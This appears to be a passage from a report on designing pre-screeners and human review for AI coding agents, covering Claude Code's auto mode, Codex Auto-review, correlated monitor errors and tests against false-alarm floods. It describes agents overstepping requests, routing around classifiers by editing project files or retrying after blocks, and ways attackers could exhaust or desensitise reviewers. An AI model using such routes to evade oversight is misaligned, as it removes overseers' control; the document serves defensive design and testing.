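Reviewers would get 81 alarms a day instead of 119, but they would see 14.3 dangerous actions instead of 11.6. If they caught 90% of those, they would stop 12.9 instead of 10.4 and have about a third of their time left over. The other 7.1 dangerous actions would get through because the trigger would miss 3.2, the pre-screener would clear 2.5 and reviewers would approve 1.4.

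Each stage multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by the share of dangerous actions it passes on divided by the share of safe actions it passes on. The odds start at 1 to 499. The trigger multiplies them by 0.841 ÷ 0.067, or about 12.6, and the pre-screener by 0.85 ÷ 0.10, or 8.5. The result is about 107 to 499, or the 17.7% in the table. A high ratio isn't enough, because a pre-screener could have one while clearing nearly every alarm. In this example it also has to pass on at least 69% of true alarms, or reviewers would see fewer dangerous actions than with the stricter threshold alone.

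Both shares must come from tests on alarms, not on ordinary actions. Harmless actions set off a trigger because they look dangerous, and the pre-screener will mistake many of them for dangerous ones too. If it passed on 10% of all harmless actions but 40% of those the trigger had flagged, reviewers would get 281 alarms a day, more than twice their budget.

A pre-screener also needs to add something the trigger lacked, such as the contents of a script, the earlier part of the session or more time to reason. If it only applied a stricter threshold to the same risk score, it would need a threshold of about 2.47 to clear 90% of the false alarms, and it would then pass on only 61% of the true ones. The company could get the same result without a second model by raising the trigger's own threshold.

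### When two checks make the same mistakes

It is tempting to test two checks separately and multiply their error rates, but this is right only if their errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of dangerous actions, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

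Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and positive if the checks tend to miss the same actions. Suppose the first check misses 10% of dangerous actions and the second misses 5%. Both would miss 0.5% of dangerous actions if their errors were independent, and 5% if the first check also missed every action the second one missed.

Whether this overlap does harm depends on how the designer connects the checks.

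| A person sees the action if | Lost with independent errors | Lost with complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Either check flags it | 0.5% | 5% |
| Both checks flag it | 14.5% | 10% |

A trigger followed by a pre-screener belongs in the bottom row. Shared misses reduce the extra losses there, since a pre-screener can't clear an action that the trigger never flagged. But the checks will probably share false alarms too, which leaves more of them for people to review. Overlap does the most harm where the designer relies on one check to catch another's mistakes. This applies to a pre-screener that judges an agent's actions, because the agent has already decided that those actions are acceptable.

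There is only weak evidence that using a model from a different developer reduces joint misses. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on simple true or false statements, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. At the miss rates of 10% and 5% used above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses from 2.9% to 2.2%, still more than four times the rate for independent checks.

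A more accurate pre-screener is therefore usually a better choice than one that is merely different. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. As models improve, they may increasingly share the mistakes that remain. Both studies used questions with fixed answers, so the correlations for agents' actions could be quite different.

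### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented pre-screener for agents is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. Many actions never reach it. Tools that only read or search files run without a check, and so do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. The agent can also edit files inside the project freely, because version control lets the user inspect and undo the changes. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

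The classifier is a language model that runs in up to two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted.

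From these figures, the reasoning stage passes on about 5% of the filter's false alarms (0.4 ÷ 8.5) and 89% of its true ones (83 ÷ 93.4). It does better on both counts than the pre-screener in the running example, even though it only reasons about the same evidence the filter had. But 52 actions are too few for a precise estimate. If the classifier missed nine of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It is fairly clear that the reasoning stage increases misses, because it also raised them from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

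In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might do so by overwriting the project's shared history, which the request doesn't cover. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

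The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something. Leaving out tool output protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file for a model to read. But if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier everything, and it did worse on overeager actions. Showing it only the actions led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

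Auto mode mostly replaces the reviewer instead of filtering the reviewer's queue, because a person hears about blocked actions only after three in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm does little harm because the agent can try another route, but this also gives the agent more chances to get past the classifier. If each of three attempts at the same goal had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower because the classifier would probably judge similar attempts similarly, and the agent has instructions not to work around a block.

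Anthropic has since given the classifier more evidence. The classifier now receives a list of what would be lost before the agent discards uncommitted work, and information on whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the changes with synthetic attacks planted in real coding sessions. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

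By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions still started in manual mode.

### Actions that skip the screener

A classifier can only catch actions that are sent to it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the request authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81%).

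Of the 142, only 91 reached the classifier, which blocked 27. The same multiplication applies as before:

64% reached the classifier × 30% blocked ≈ 19% stopped

The other 51 were edits to files inside the project. Ji and colleagues had put the lists of jobs and stored files there, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting an item, it often edited the list instead. It wasn't trying to evade the check. More than a third of all the actions in the test were made this way.

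These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected accidental overreach from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other in an environment where, unlike in most projects, editing a project file could cancel someone's job. They also ran the test months before Anthropic's August improvements. Even so, the classifier wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless actions it received and missed 70% of the harmful ones, which suggests it is much less reliable when a request is vague. A designer should test a pre-screener separately on vague requests and check whether each exempt category is still harmless in the company's own systems.

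### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. An action that needs to go outside normally requires the user's approval. Auto-review, released in April 2026, sends most of these requests to a separate agent instead. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

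| Step | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Users had three interruptions with Auto-review, compared with the 720 they would have had in manual mode. The sandbox accounted for much of this reduction, since it removed the need for any review of 93% of the actions. If too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, advises users to adjust the sandbox first instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy requests forever.

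The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had approved themselves. This is good evidence that Auto-review rarely blocks requests users would approve, but weak evidence that its approvals are safe, because some of those users may have approved requests without reading them.

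Trębacz and colleagues used mostly synthetic tests to measure safety. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. The researchers say many of the extra misses were too minor to matter.

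| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a check | Reading, and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Evidence the screener receives | User's messages and agent's actions | Also tool output and the agent's visible messages |
| Halts the agent after | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
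| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |

The miss rates in the last row don't show which product is safer, because synthetic cases are often easier than real ones. Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the products directly on prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these results.

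Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In tests, attackers misled it into approving commands. It also offers little protection against a model that is hiding its intentions, because the model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

### Showing the screener what a command does

Two checks that read the same text can miss the same danger, even if they use very different models, because a command may not show what the script it runs will do. Caper, the system that first runs each command in an isolated copy, gives the approving model a short report of what happened there.

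To measure the benefit, *Shall We Approve?* built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Claude Code's built-in classifier, the agent caused the harm in 62.7% of the tasks. Replacing the classifier with Caper reduced this to 6.9%. An OpenAI model did the judging in both cases, so the comparison is fair, but 62.7% is not the rate for auto mode as Anthropic sells it. On an older benchmark that the researchers hadn't designed around hidden code, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10%.

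The results on the safe twins show why giving the approving model better evidence works better than making it more cautious. In a simpler agent set-up, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins without the report and 1% with it, and less harm got through with the report as well. Asking the model to read the files and predict the effects prevented slightly more harm than running the command, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A prediction leaves the effects uncertain, so a model that errs towards blocking produces false alarms.

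A script could evade a trial run by detecting the isolated copy and doing nothing harmful there, or by waiting a day before doing damage. Neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this. Caper also has to cut off the network during the trial run, because it can't get data back once the script has sent it out.

### Reducing human attention without removing it

The largest trial of automated screening was in medicine, where it helped radiologists look for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 Swedish women, randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist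 read each of the others.

The AI-supported group did at least as well as the control group on every main measure. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both, so healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI caused many more missed cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the reading workload fell by 44.2%. If that figure counts readings, the average fell from two per examination to about 1.12, so only about one woman in eight had a second reading.

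Unlike auto mode and Auto-review, the AI in this trial never cleared anyone by itself. It determined how much human attention each case received. The radiologists could also see its score and, for high-scoring examinations, marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the cases and how much from marking suspicious areas. Sánchez adds that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

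Norwegian data suggest how many cancers fully automatic clearing would miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports AI scores for 13,896 past examinations, including 1,254 of women with cancer. The lowest score covered 21.9% of examinations and 26 of the cancers (2.1%). Radiologists had found only three of those 26 at screening. The other 23 were found later, so reading the images had not helped those women. Automatically clearing the lowest score would therefore have missed three of the 949 cancers found at screening, while clearing every score below 10 would have missed 69. A designer can test a pre-screener the same way, by counting only the cleared true alarms that reviewers would have caught when paying attention.

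People can also repeat the screener's mistakes. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI support. With AI support, they found 16 cancers that they missed without it, but missed 39 that they found without it. They also raised far fewer false alarms, so they may have become generally less willing to call something cancer. The mix of cases was very different from ordinary screening, and the Swedish trial found the opposite effect on detection. Still, it seems sensible to ask reviewers of agent actions for their own judgement before showing them the pre-screener's. Otherwise, when an alarm arrives marked "probably harmless", they may approve the action without judging it for themselves.

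### Sorting alarms by severity

An automated check can also set how forcefully each alarm interrupts. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for dangerous drug combinations. Only one displayed its alerts differently according to severity. According to the summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at that hospital and 34% at the other.

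The hospital with tiers reached 100% because it did not allow doctors to override the most severe alerts. The result shows that a hospital can enforce a small set of rules without stopping work, but it does not show that a severity label made doctors read more carefully. The study also compared only two hospitals, which could have differed in other ways.

Elsewhere, labelling alerts as severe has achieved very little. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. One pair of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts, and the software often did not account for facts about the patient that would have ruled out a problem. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The doctors were probably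 right to override most of the alerts, so the label did little to identify real dangers.

Tiers therefore need the same accuracy as any other trigger, and the top tier needs it most. The review *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus even on how many levels of severity there should be, and noted that the companies that classify drug interactions don't know the individual patient. An agent's pre-screener has much the same limitation if it can detect that a command deletes a database but not whether anyone still uses that database.

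### Does screening push people out of oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues' warning about lost skills applies directly to pre-screeners. They trace it to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rarely intervene lose track of what the system is doing, which gradually pushes them out of oversight altogether. Sánchez cites some evidence of lost skills in medicine. In a colonoscopy study, doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could be responsible.

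The usual reply is that the people being replaced were approving actions inattentively and so provided very little protection. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while its classifier stopped 89%. I find this persuasive for a screener that blocks actions itself.

The case for a pre-screener is much weaker if it only passes alarms on. If the example company's reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous actions whatever their workload, they would stop 2.3 a day by reviewing all 684 alarms, but only 1.9 by reviewing the 81 that a pre-screener passed on.

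Pre-screening helps only if reviewers become more attentive, and Yan's participants did not when they had fewer prompts. Improvement is more likely here, because the pre-screener would raise the share of true alarms from one in 40 to more than one in six, and people respond more readily to alarms that are often true. But the company shouldn't count on it. It would be safer to refuse every action the pre-screener passes to reviewers unless a reviewer gives a specific reason to allow it. Inattentive reviewers would then mostly leave some of the 67 harmless actions blocked, instead of letting the 14.3 dangerous ones through.

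The reply also compares screening with average reviewers rather than careful ones. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Which cases should bypass the pre-screener

Severe and irreversible actions are the clearest candidates for bypassing the pre-screener, because a wrong clearance can't be corrected later. In the running example, about 35 actions a day affect live customer systems and score above 1.5. The company could send all of these straight to a person, along with the 20 unfamiliar actions it might reserve reviews for. Unfamiliar actions should bypass the pre-screener because nobody has measured its error rate on them.

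To make room, the company would raise the threshold for everything else to about 1.8. Reviewers would then get about 101 alarms a day, or 84% of their budget. Not counting any dangerous unfamiliar actions, they would see 13.3 dangerous actions a day, one fewer than if every alarm went through the pre-screener. But they would see 1.7 of the day's two most harmful actions instead of 1.4, and each of those does 50 times as much damage as an ordinary dangerous action.

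An agent's attempts to change its own permissions, switch off logging or edit the pre-screener's instructions should also go to a person, because if the pre-screener wrongly cleared one, its later decisions might be worthless too.

Auto mode's misses mostly involve misreading what the user agreed to, which only the user can clarify. An agent about to overwrite shared history could ask whether "clean up" included that. The question takes seconds to answer and needs no security expertise, but it has to go to the person who made the request, not to a central team of reviewers.

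Other actions shouldn't reach a reviewer at all. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. When a company already knows it would refuse an action, an automatic refusal saves reviewers' attention and ensures that a tired reviewer can't approve it by mistake.

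Finally, the designer has to decide what happens when the pre-screener crashes or takes too long. Codex tells its agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe, but the action still might be. If the example company's pre-screener failed for a whole day and every alarm went to reviewers, they would get 684. The company should hold the flagged actions, let reviewers take the most severe first, and run the rest through the pre-screener once it is working again.

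## Testing the design against deliberate false-alarm flooding

An attacker who controlled a few of the example company's agents could have them take harmless actions that look dangerous. If these decoys added 1,000 alarms a day to the usual 119, reviewers would have time to read only about one alarm in nine. The designer should test which floods would defeat the trigger before an attacker finds out.

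### What a tester should vary

The number of decoys matters mainly relative to how many extra alarms reviewers can handle. With a threshold of 2.4, the company's reviewers get 93 alarms a day and have time for 27 more. A test should therefore include floods of slightly fewer and slightly more than 27 decoys a day, as well as one large enough to overwhelm the reviewers.

The tester should also vary how many sources the decoys come from. A limit on each agent's alarms may work well against one hijacked agent but fail against a hundred. The same is true of limits on each login or each system the agents use.

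Decoys can also vary in how closely they resemble real danger. A weak decoy scores just above the threshold. A stronger one might outscore most real dangers, request the same kind of action as the real attack, or fool the pre-screener as well as the trigger.

Four flood sizes, three numbers of sources and three degrees of resemblance make 36 combinations, or 72 if each is tested as both a sudden burst and a slow trickle. The company can try them all by adding decoys to a recording of past alarms and counting how many known dangerous actions would still reach a reviewer. Using a recording also means the test can't hide a real alarm in the live queue.

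### Used-up reviews and worn-down trust

A recording can show whether a flood of false alarms would use up the available reviews, leaving the dangerous action unreviewed, but not whether it would wear down reviewers' trust in the alarms so much that someone opens the action and approves it.

A small flood can wear down reviewers' trust if it targets one kind of alarm. If an attacker spread 27 decoys a day across all kinds of alarm, the share of true alarms would fall only from 11.6% to 9%, which reviewers might not notice. But suppose reviewers usually get two alarms a day about the payroll database, and one in five is true. Adding 20 decoys a day about that database would keep the total within the attention budget, but only about one payroll alarm in 55 would then be true. After a month, reviewers might approve payroll requests without reading them.

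To measure this, the company could send some reviewers these decoys for several weeks and give a control group the same number of varied alarms. Both groups would then get the same dangerous payroll requests, which would never run. If the first group caught fewer of them, lost trust would be a better explanation than lack of time. Repeating the comparison after the decoys stopped would show how long the effect lasted. This experiment takes far more work than replaying a recording, so the company should save it for the few floods that seem most dangerous.

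A flood could also make reviewers trust the pre-screener too much. If the pre-screener correctly marked hundreds of decoys as "probably harmless", reviewers might believe the same label on the real attack.

### Turan's simulated flood

In June 2026, Turan simulated how a reviewer's fatigue affects both ordinary oversight and a deliberate flood. No people were tested.

The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Most were deliberately difficult, including 23 that were disguised or adversarial and 12 that looked alarming but were harmless. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. The scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that, to catch every dangerous action, the guard had to defer nearly every safe one too.

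Turan assumed that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have done *C* reviews. After *n* reviews, where *n* is greater than *C*, the catch rate is

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

but never less than 20%. If *C* is 25, the catch rate is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 50% after 50 and 20% from 65 onwards. Turan then varied the guard's threshold to find the share of actions it should defer.

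| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best share to defer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard defers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Deferring everything was always worse than deferring somewhat less, because reviewing safe actions tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrived. But the best share to defer was still well above what the reviewer could handle carefully. When *C* was 25, it was 80 of the 125 actions. Exceeding the attention budget helped because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, whereas nobody catches the ones the guard allows. A guard with more accurate scores could presumably defer much less.

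To simulate flooding, Turan had an attacker take harmless filler actions before a malicious one, and set *C*, the number of deferrals after which the reviewer begins to tire, to 25. One guard deferred 88% of routine actions and the other 26%. For the reviewer to begin to tire, the attacker therefore needs about 28 fillers (25 ÷ 0.88) against the first guard and 96 (25 ÷ 0.26) against the second.

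With 50 fillers, the reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time under the high-deferral guard and never under the low-deferral guard. With about 110, the reviewer approved it 10% of the time under the low-deferral guard. With about 250, the attack succeeded roughly 80% of the time under both guards. The attacker needed about 3.4 times as many fillers when the guard deferred less, which is a modest obstacle if a hijacked agent can produce them automatically.

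The comparison is biased toward the low-deferral guard because it counts only malicious actions that a reviewer approves. A guard that defers less will also let more dangerous actions run without review, so an attacker might not need a flood. The simulated reviewer catches every malicious action at first, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The assumed curve also doesn't allow for recovery after a break.

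Turan says the best deferral rate is below 100% because of the assumed fatigue curve. If reviewers didn't tire, deferring everything would let the least danger through. Turan proposes measuring the curve in a study with real reviewers, and believes it would be the first such study for agent actions.

### Why a fixed order can be exploited

An attacker who knows which cases reviewers will skip may not need to tire them out. Suppose reviewers get two kinds of alarm, for data theft and deletion, but have time to inspect only one kind each day. An undetected theft costs the company $30,000 and an undetected deletion $10,000. The attacker knows the company's rule for choosing which kind to inspect and picks whichever attack does more expected damage.

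| Rule | Attacker's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always inspect theft alarms | Deletion | $10,000 |
| Toss a coin | Theft | $15,000 |
| Inspect theft alarms 75% of the time and deletion alarms 25% | Either | $7,500 |

Always inspecting the more serious alarms seems sensible, but it guarantees that a deletion will succeed. Tossing a coin is even worse here, because it leaves the costlier attack uninspected half the time. The best rule makes both attacks equally attractive. If *p* is the chance of inspecting theft alarms, then

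$30,000 × (1 − *p*) = $10,000 × *p*

which gives *p* = 0.75. The company can safely publish these odds, as long as the attacker can't find out the day's choice before acting. It could make that choice after the day's alarms have arrived.

Researchers call such problems alert-prioritization games. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) studied staff who might look up patients' records without a good reason. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff opened records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts, for example by opening the record of someone with the same surname. Their method used calculated probabilities to randomly pick one of several orders for checking the types of alert, and limited the time auditors could spend on each type.

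Yan and colleagues tested this on a smaller problem based on the hospital's logs and on a set of credit card applications. In both, checking the most valuable targets first tended to do very poorly, because violators could predict it. Choosing the order at random, without calculating the odds, also did much worse than the optimised method. In the hospital test, which averaged about 420 alerts a day, 90 audits a day were enough to deter every simulated violator. This result depended on violators having something to lose if caught. An employee might lose a job, but an outsider using a hijacked agent may risk very little.

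In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) modelled an attacker who adapted over time, knew the defender's policy and could see which alerts were still waiting. The researchers used machine learning to find the best attack against the current defence, then the best defence against the current attacks, and added each to a collection. They repeated this until neither side could improve much. The final defence chose at random among the defence policies in the collection, with calculated probabilities.

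A test based on recorded network traffic had about 92,000 false alerts every half-hour, and the defender could inspect about 1,000 alerts. The learned policy did 50% better than dividing inspections equally among the types of alert. Equal division did much better than following the detector's built-in priorities.

Part of this gain came from attacks that set off several types of alert. One attack produced 862 alerts of a type that usually had about 1,600 false alerts, so inspecting one alert of that type at random had a 35% chance of finding the attack. The same attack produced only two alerts of a type with 44,100 false alerts. A learned policy can take advantage of this difference. The company would probably gain less, because a dangerous agent action often raises only one alarm.

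Later work has strengthened the case for randomness but has not tested it against floods. *SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) applied a different learning algorithm to Tong and colleagues' game and cut the defender's losses by up to a further 30%. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) proves that, in its game, a defender with too few detectors must place them at random to play optimally. The best strategy sometimes leaves parts of a network unmonitored, so a designer should check what a calculated policy would leave unchecked.

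The attackers in the hospital and network games choose what to attack but can't add decoys. Yan and colleagues assume that manipulating the number of alerts wouldn't be worthwhile for an attacker, and in Tong and colleagues' game, false alerts come only from normal activity. Random inspection offers much less protection when attackers can add decoys. If reviewers can inspect 30 theft alarms a day and only 30 arrive, they will see every one. If an attacker adds 300 decoys of the same type, reviewers choosing at random have only a 9% chance of inspecting any given alarm.

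*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviewed 87 studies and found that tests against adaptive attackers were rare. Such tests were largely missing from work on ranking alerts and on screening them with language models. Only nine of the studies used real alert data from a security centre or a live deployment.

### A flood against a simulated security centre

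One older study, *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), tested a flood in a simulated security centre. An average of 1,919 alerts arrived each hour, and analysts could inspect 1,920. Managers also had 28,800 extra inspections to use over two weeks. One program had learned when to call in extra analysts, and Shah and colleagues trained another to send extra alerts at the worst times.

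When the attacker had 28,800 decoys and a daily limit, average waits stayed below two hours in all 500 runs. With 10% more decoys, waits passed the centre's four-hour limit in 22% of hours, although the flood was about 5% of the centre's normal alert volume. It succeeded because the centre was already using almost all of its regular capacity, so a small flood could exhaust the reserve.

A second attack needed no extra decoys. The defending program could add inspections only in blocks of 60, and it had trained against attackers who also sent decoys in blocks of 60. When the attacker sent multiples of 30 instead, the program added too many inspections and ran out of extra ones too early. Waits then exceeded four hours in 12% of hours. After Shah and colleagues retrained the program on this attack, waits stayed below two hours in 95% of hours, and a further search found no harmful attack.

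A tester should therefore look for rules that let a small flood take up a lot of reviewers' time. If ten alarms in ten minutes bring in a standby reviewer for a whole shift, for example, an attacker could send ten at a time until nobody was left on standby. The simulation measured only delay, so it can't show whether analysts would still recognise an attack after weeks of decoys.

### Adding 1,000 decoys to the running example

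To compare the methods, suppose the company uses its usual threshold of 2.3 and gets 1,000 decoys a day. Reviewers still read 120 cases carefully and catch 90% of the dangerous ones they read. Without the flood, they would stop 10.4 dangerous actions a day.

If reviewers choose at random among the flagged cases, they stop

11.6 × (120 ÷ 1,119) × 0.9 ≈ 1.1

If the decoys scored like ordinary false alarms, reviewers would do better by taking the highest scores first. The dangerous actions would tend to rank near the top, and reviewers would stop about 5.2 of them. But if every decoy outscored every dangerous action, reviewers would stop none. The ranking method that Uetz and colleagues tested might have a related weakness, because an attacker could set off varied alerts on one machine to push an attack on another down the list.

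Limiting each agent to 10 alarms a day nearly restores normal service if all the decoys come from one agent. Only 10 decoys then reach the queue, and reviewers stop about 9.7 dangerous actions even if they choose which alarms to review at random. If the decoys come from 100 agents, each can send 10 within the limit, and the number of dangerous actions stopped falls back to 1.1.

As with any cap, the system has to hold or refuse every action beyond the limit, because the attacker's dangerous action will probably be among them.

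Taking one case at random from each source in turn works better than a limit of 10. If each ordinary alarm comes from a different agent, reviewers facing one flooding agent would have time for all the ordinary alarms. With 100 flooding agents, there would be about 219 sources for 120 reviews, and reviewers would stop about 5.7 dangerous actions. The attacker would need around 1,000 agents to reduce that number to 1.1.

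Grouping works well if the decoys are all alike. If reviewers could settle the whole group in 15 minutes, the time three ordinary reviews take, they would stop about 10.3 dangerous actions. If the decoys formed 100 groups that took one review each, they would stop 5.7, and if no two decoys matched, only 1.1. An attacker might prefer similar decoys anyway, because reviewers who opened a few requests at random would be very unlikely to find a dangerous one hidden in the group.

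The pre-screener normally lets the company lower the threshold to 1.5 and stop 12.9 dangerous actions a day. If it forwarded 10% of the decoys to reviewers, as it does with ordinary false alarms, they would get 181 alarms a day and stop about 8.5 dangerous actions. If it forwarded every decoy, they would get 1,081 alarms and stop only 1.4 dangerous actions.

A small test reported in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) suggests that the lower figure is a realistic danger. The prototype controls when an AI agent can use a cryptographic key to sign something. When the user's intent was specific, it blocked all 60 attempts to substitute something else and sent the operator no notifications. But all the notifications could return if an attacker chose the substitute's name carefully or the user made a vague request. The prototype didn't yet limit how many notifications reached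 the operator.

| Method | Dangerous actions stopped a day | Resistance to desensitization | True alarms it may suppress | Flood that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among flagged cases | 1.1 | Poor, because only 1% of the cases read are dangerous | Any that reviewers don't draw | Any flood far above the budget |
| Highest scores first | 0 to 5.2 | Poor if decoys score highly | Those that score below the decoys | Decoys that outscore real danger |
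| Limit of 10 per source | 1.1 to 9.7 | Good if few sources take part | Those beyond a source's limit | Decoys from 100 sources |
| One case from each source in turn | 1.1 to 10.4 | Good if few sources take part | Later cases from a busy source | Decoys from about 1,000 sources |
| Grouping | 1.1 to 10.3 | Good if the decoys are alike | A dangerous action inside a group | Decoys that all differ |
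| Pre-screener with a threshold of 1.5 | 1.4 to 8.5 | Good while it clears most decoys | Those it clears by mistake | Decoys that also fool the pre-screener |

The counts are correct only if reviewers still catch 90% of the dangerous actions they read, which is least likely when nearly every case is a decoy. If reviewers who chose cases at random caught only 13.6% of those actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about one every six days.

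### Combining methods and deciding what counts as a pass

Combining methods forces an attacker to defeat several at once. Suppose the company applies the limit of 10 alarms per source before the pre-screener. If an attacker fooled the pre-screener but used only one agent, they would add 10 alarms, and reviewers could still read everything and stop 12.9 dangerous actions. If the attacker used 100 agents but the decoys didn't fool the pre-screener, reviewers would stop 8.5. To reduce that number to 1.4, the attacker would need both 100 agents and convincing decoys. A common weakness, such as a shared login that gives an attacker control of hundreds of agents, could undo this protection.

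The company can also have reviewers check high-scoring actions on live customer systems first. They would then still stop about 1.5 of the two most harmful actions each day, unless the decoys also requested access to live systems.

If the system held every unread alarm, the backlog would grow by about 1,000 cases a day, more than eight days' work for the two reviewers. About 96 of the 107 ordinary false alarms each day would be stuck in it. Someone might eventually approve cases just to make the alarms stop, as people sometimes do with repeated login prompts.

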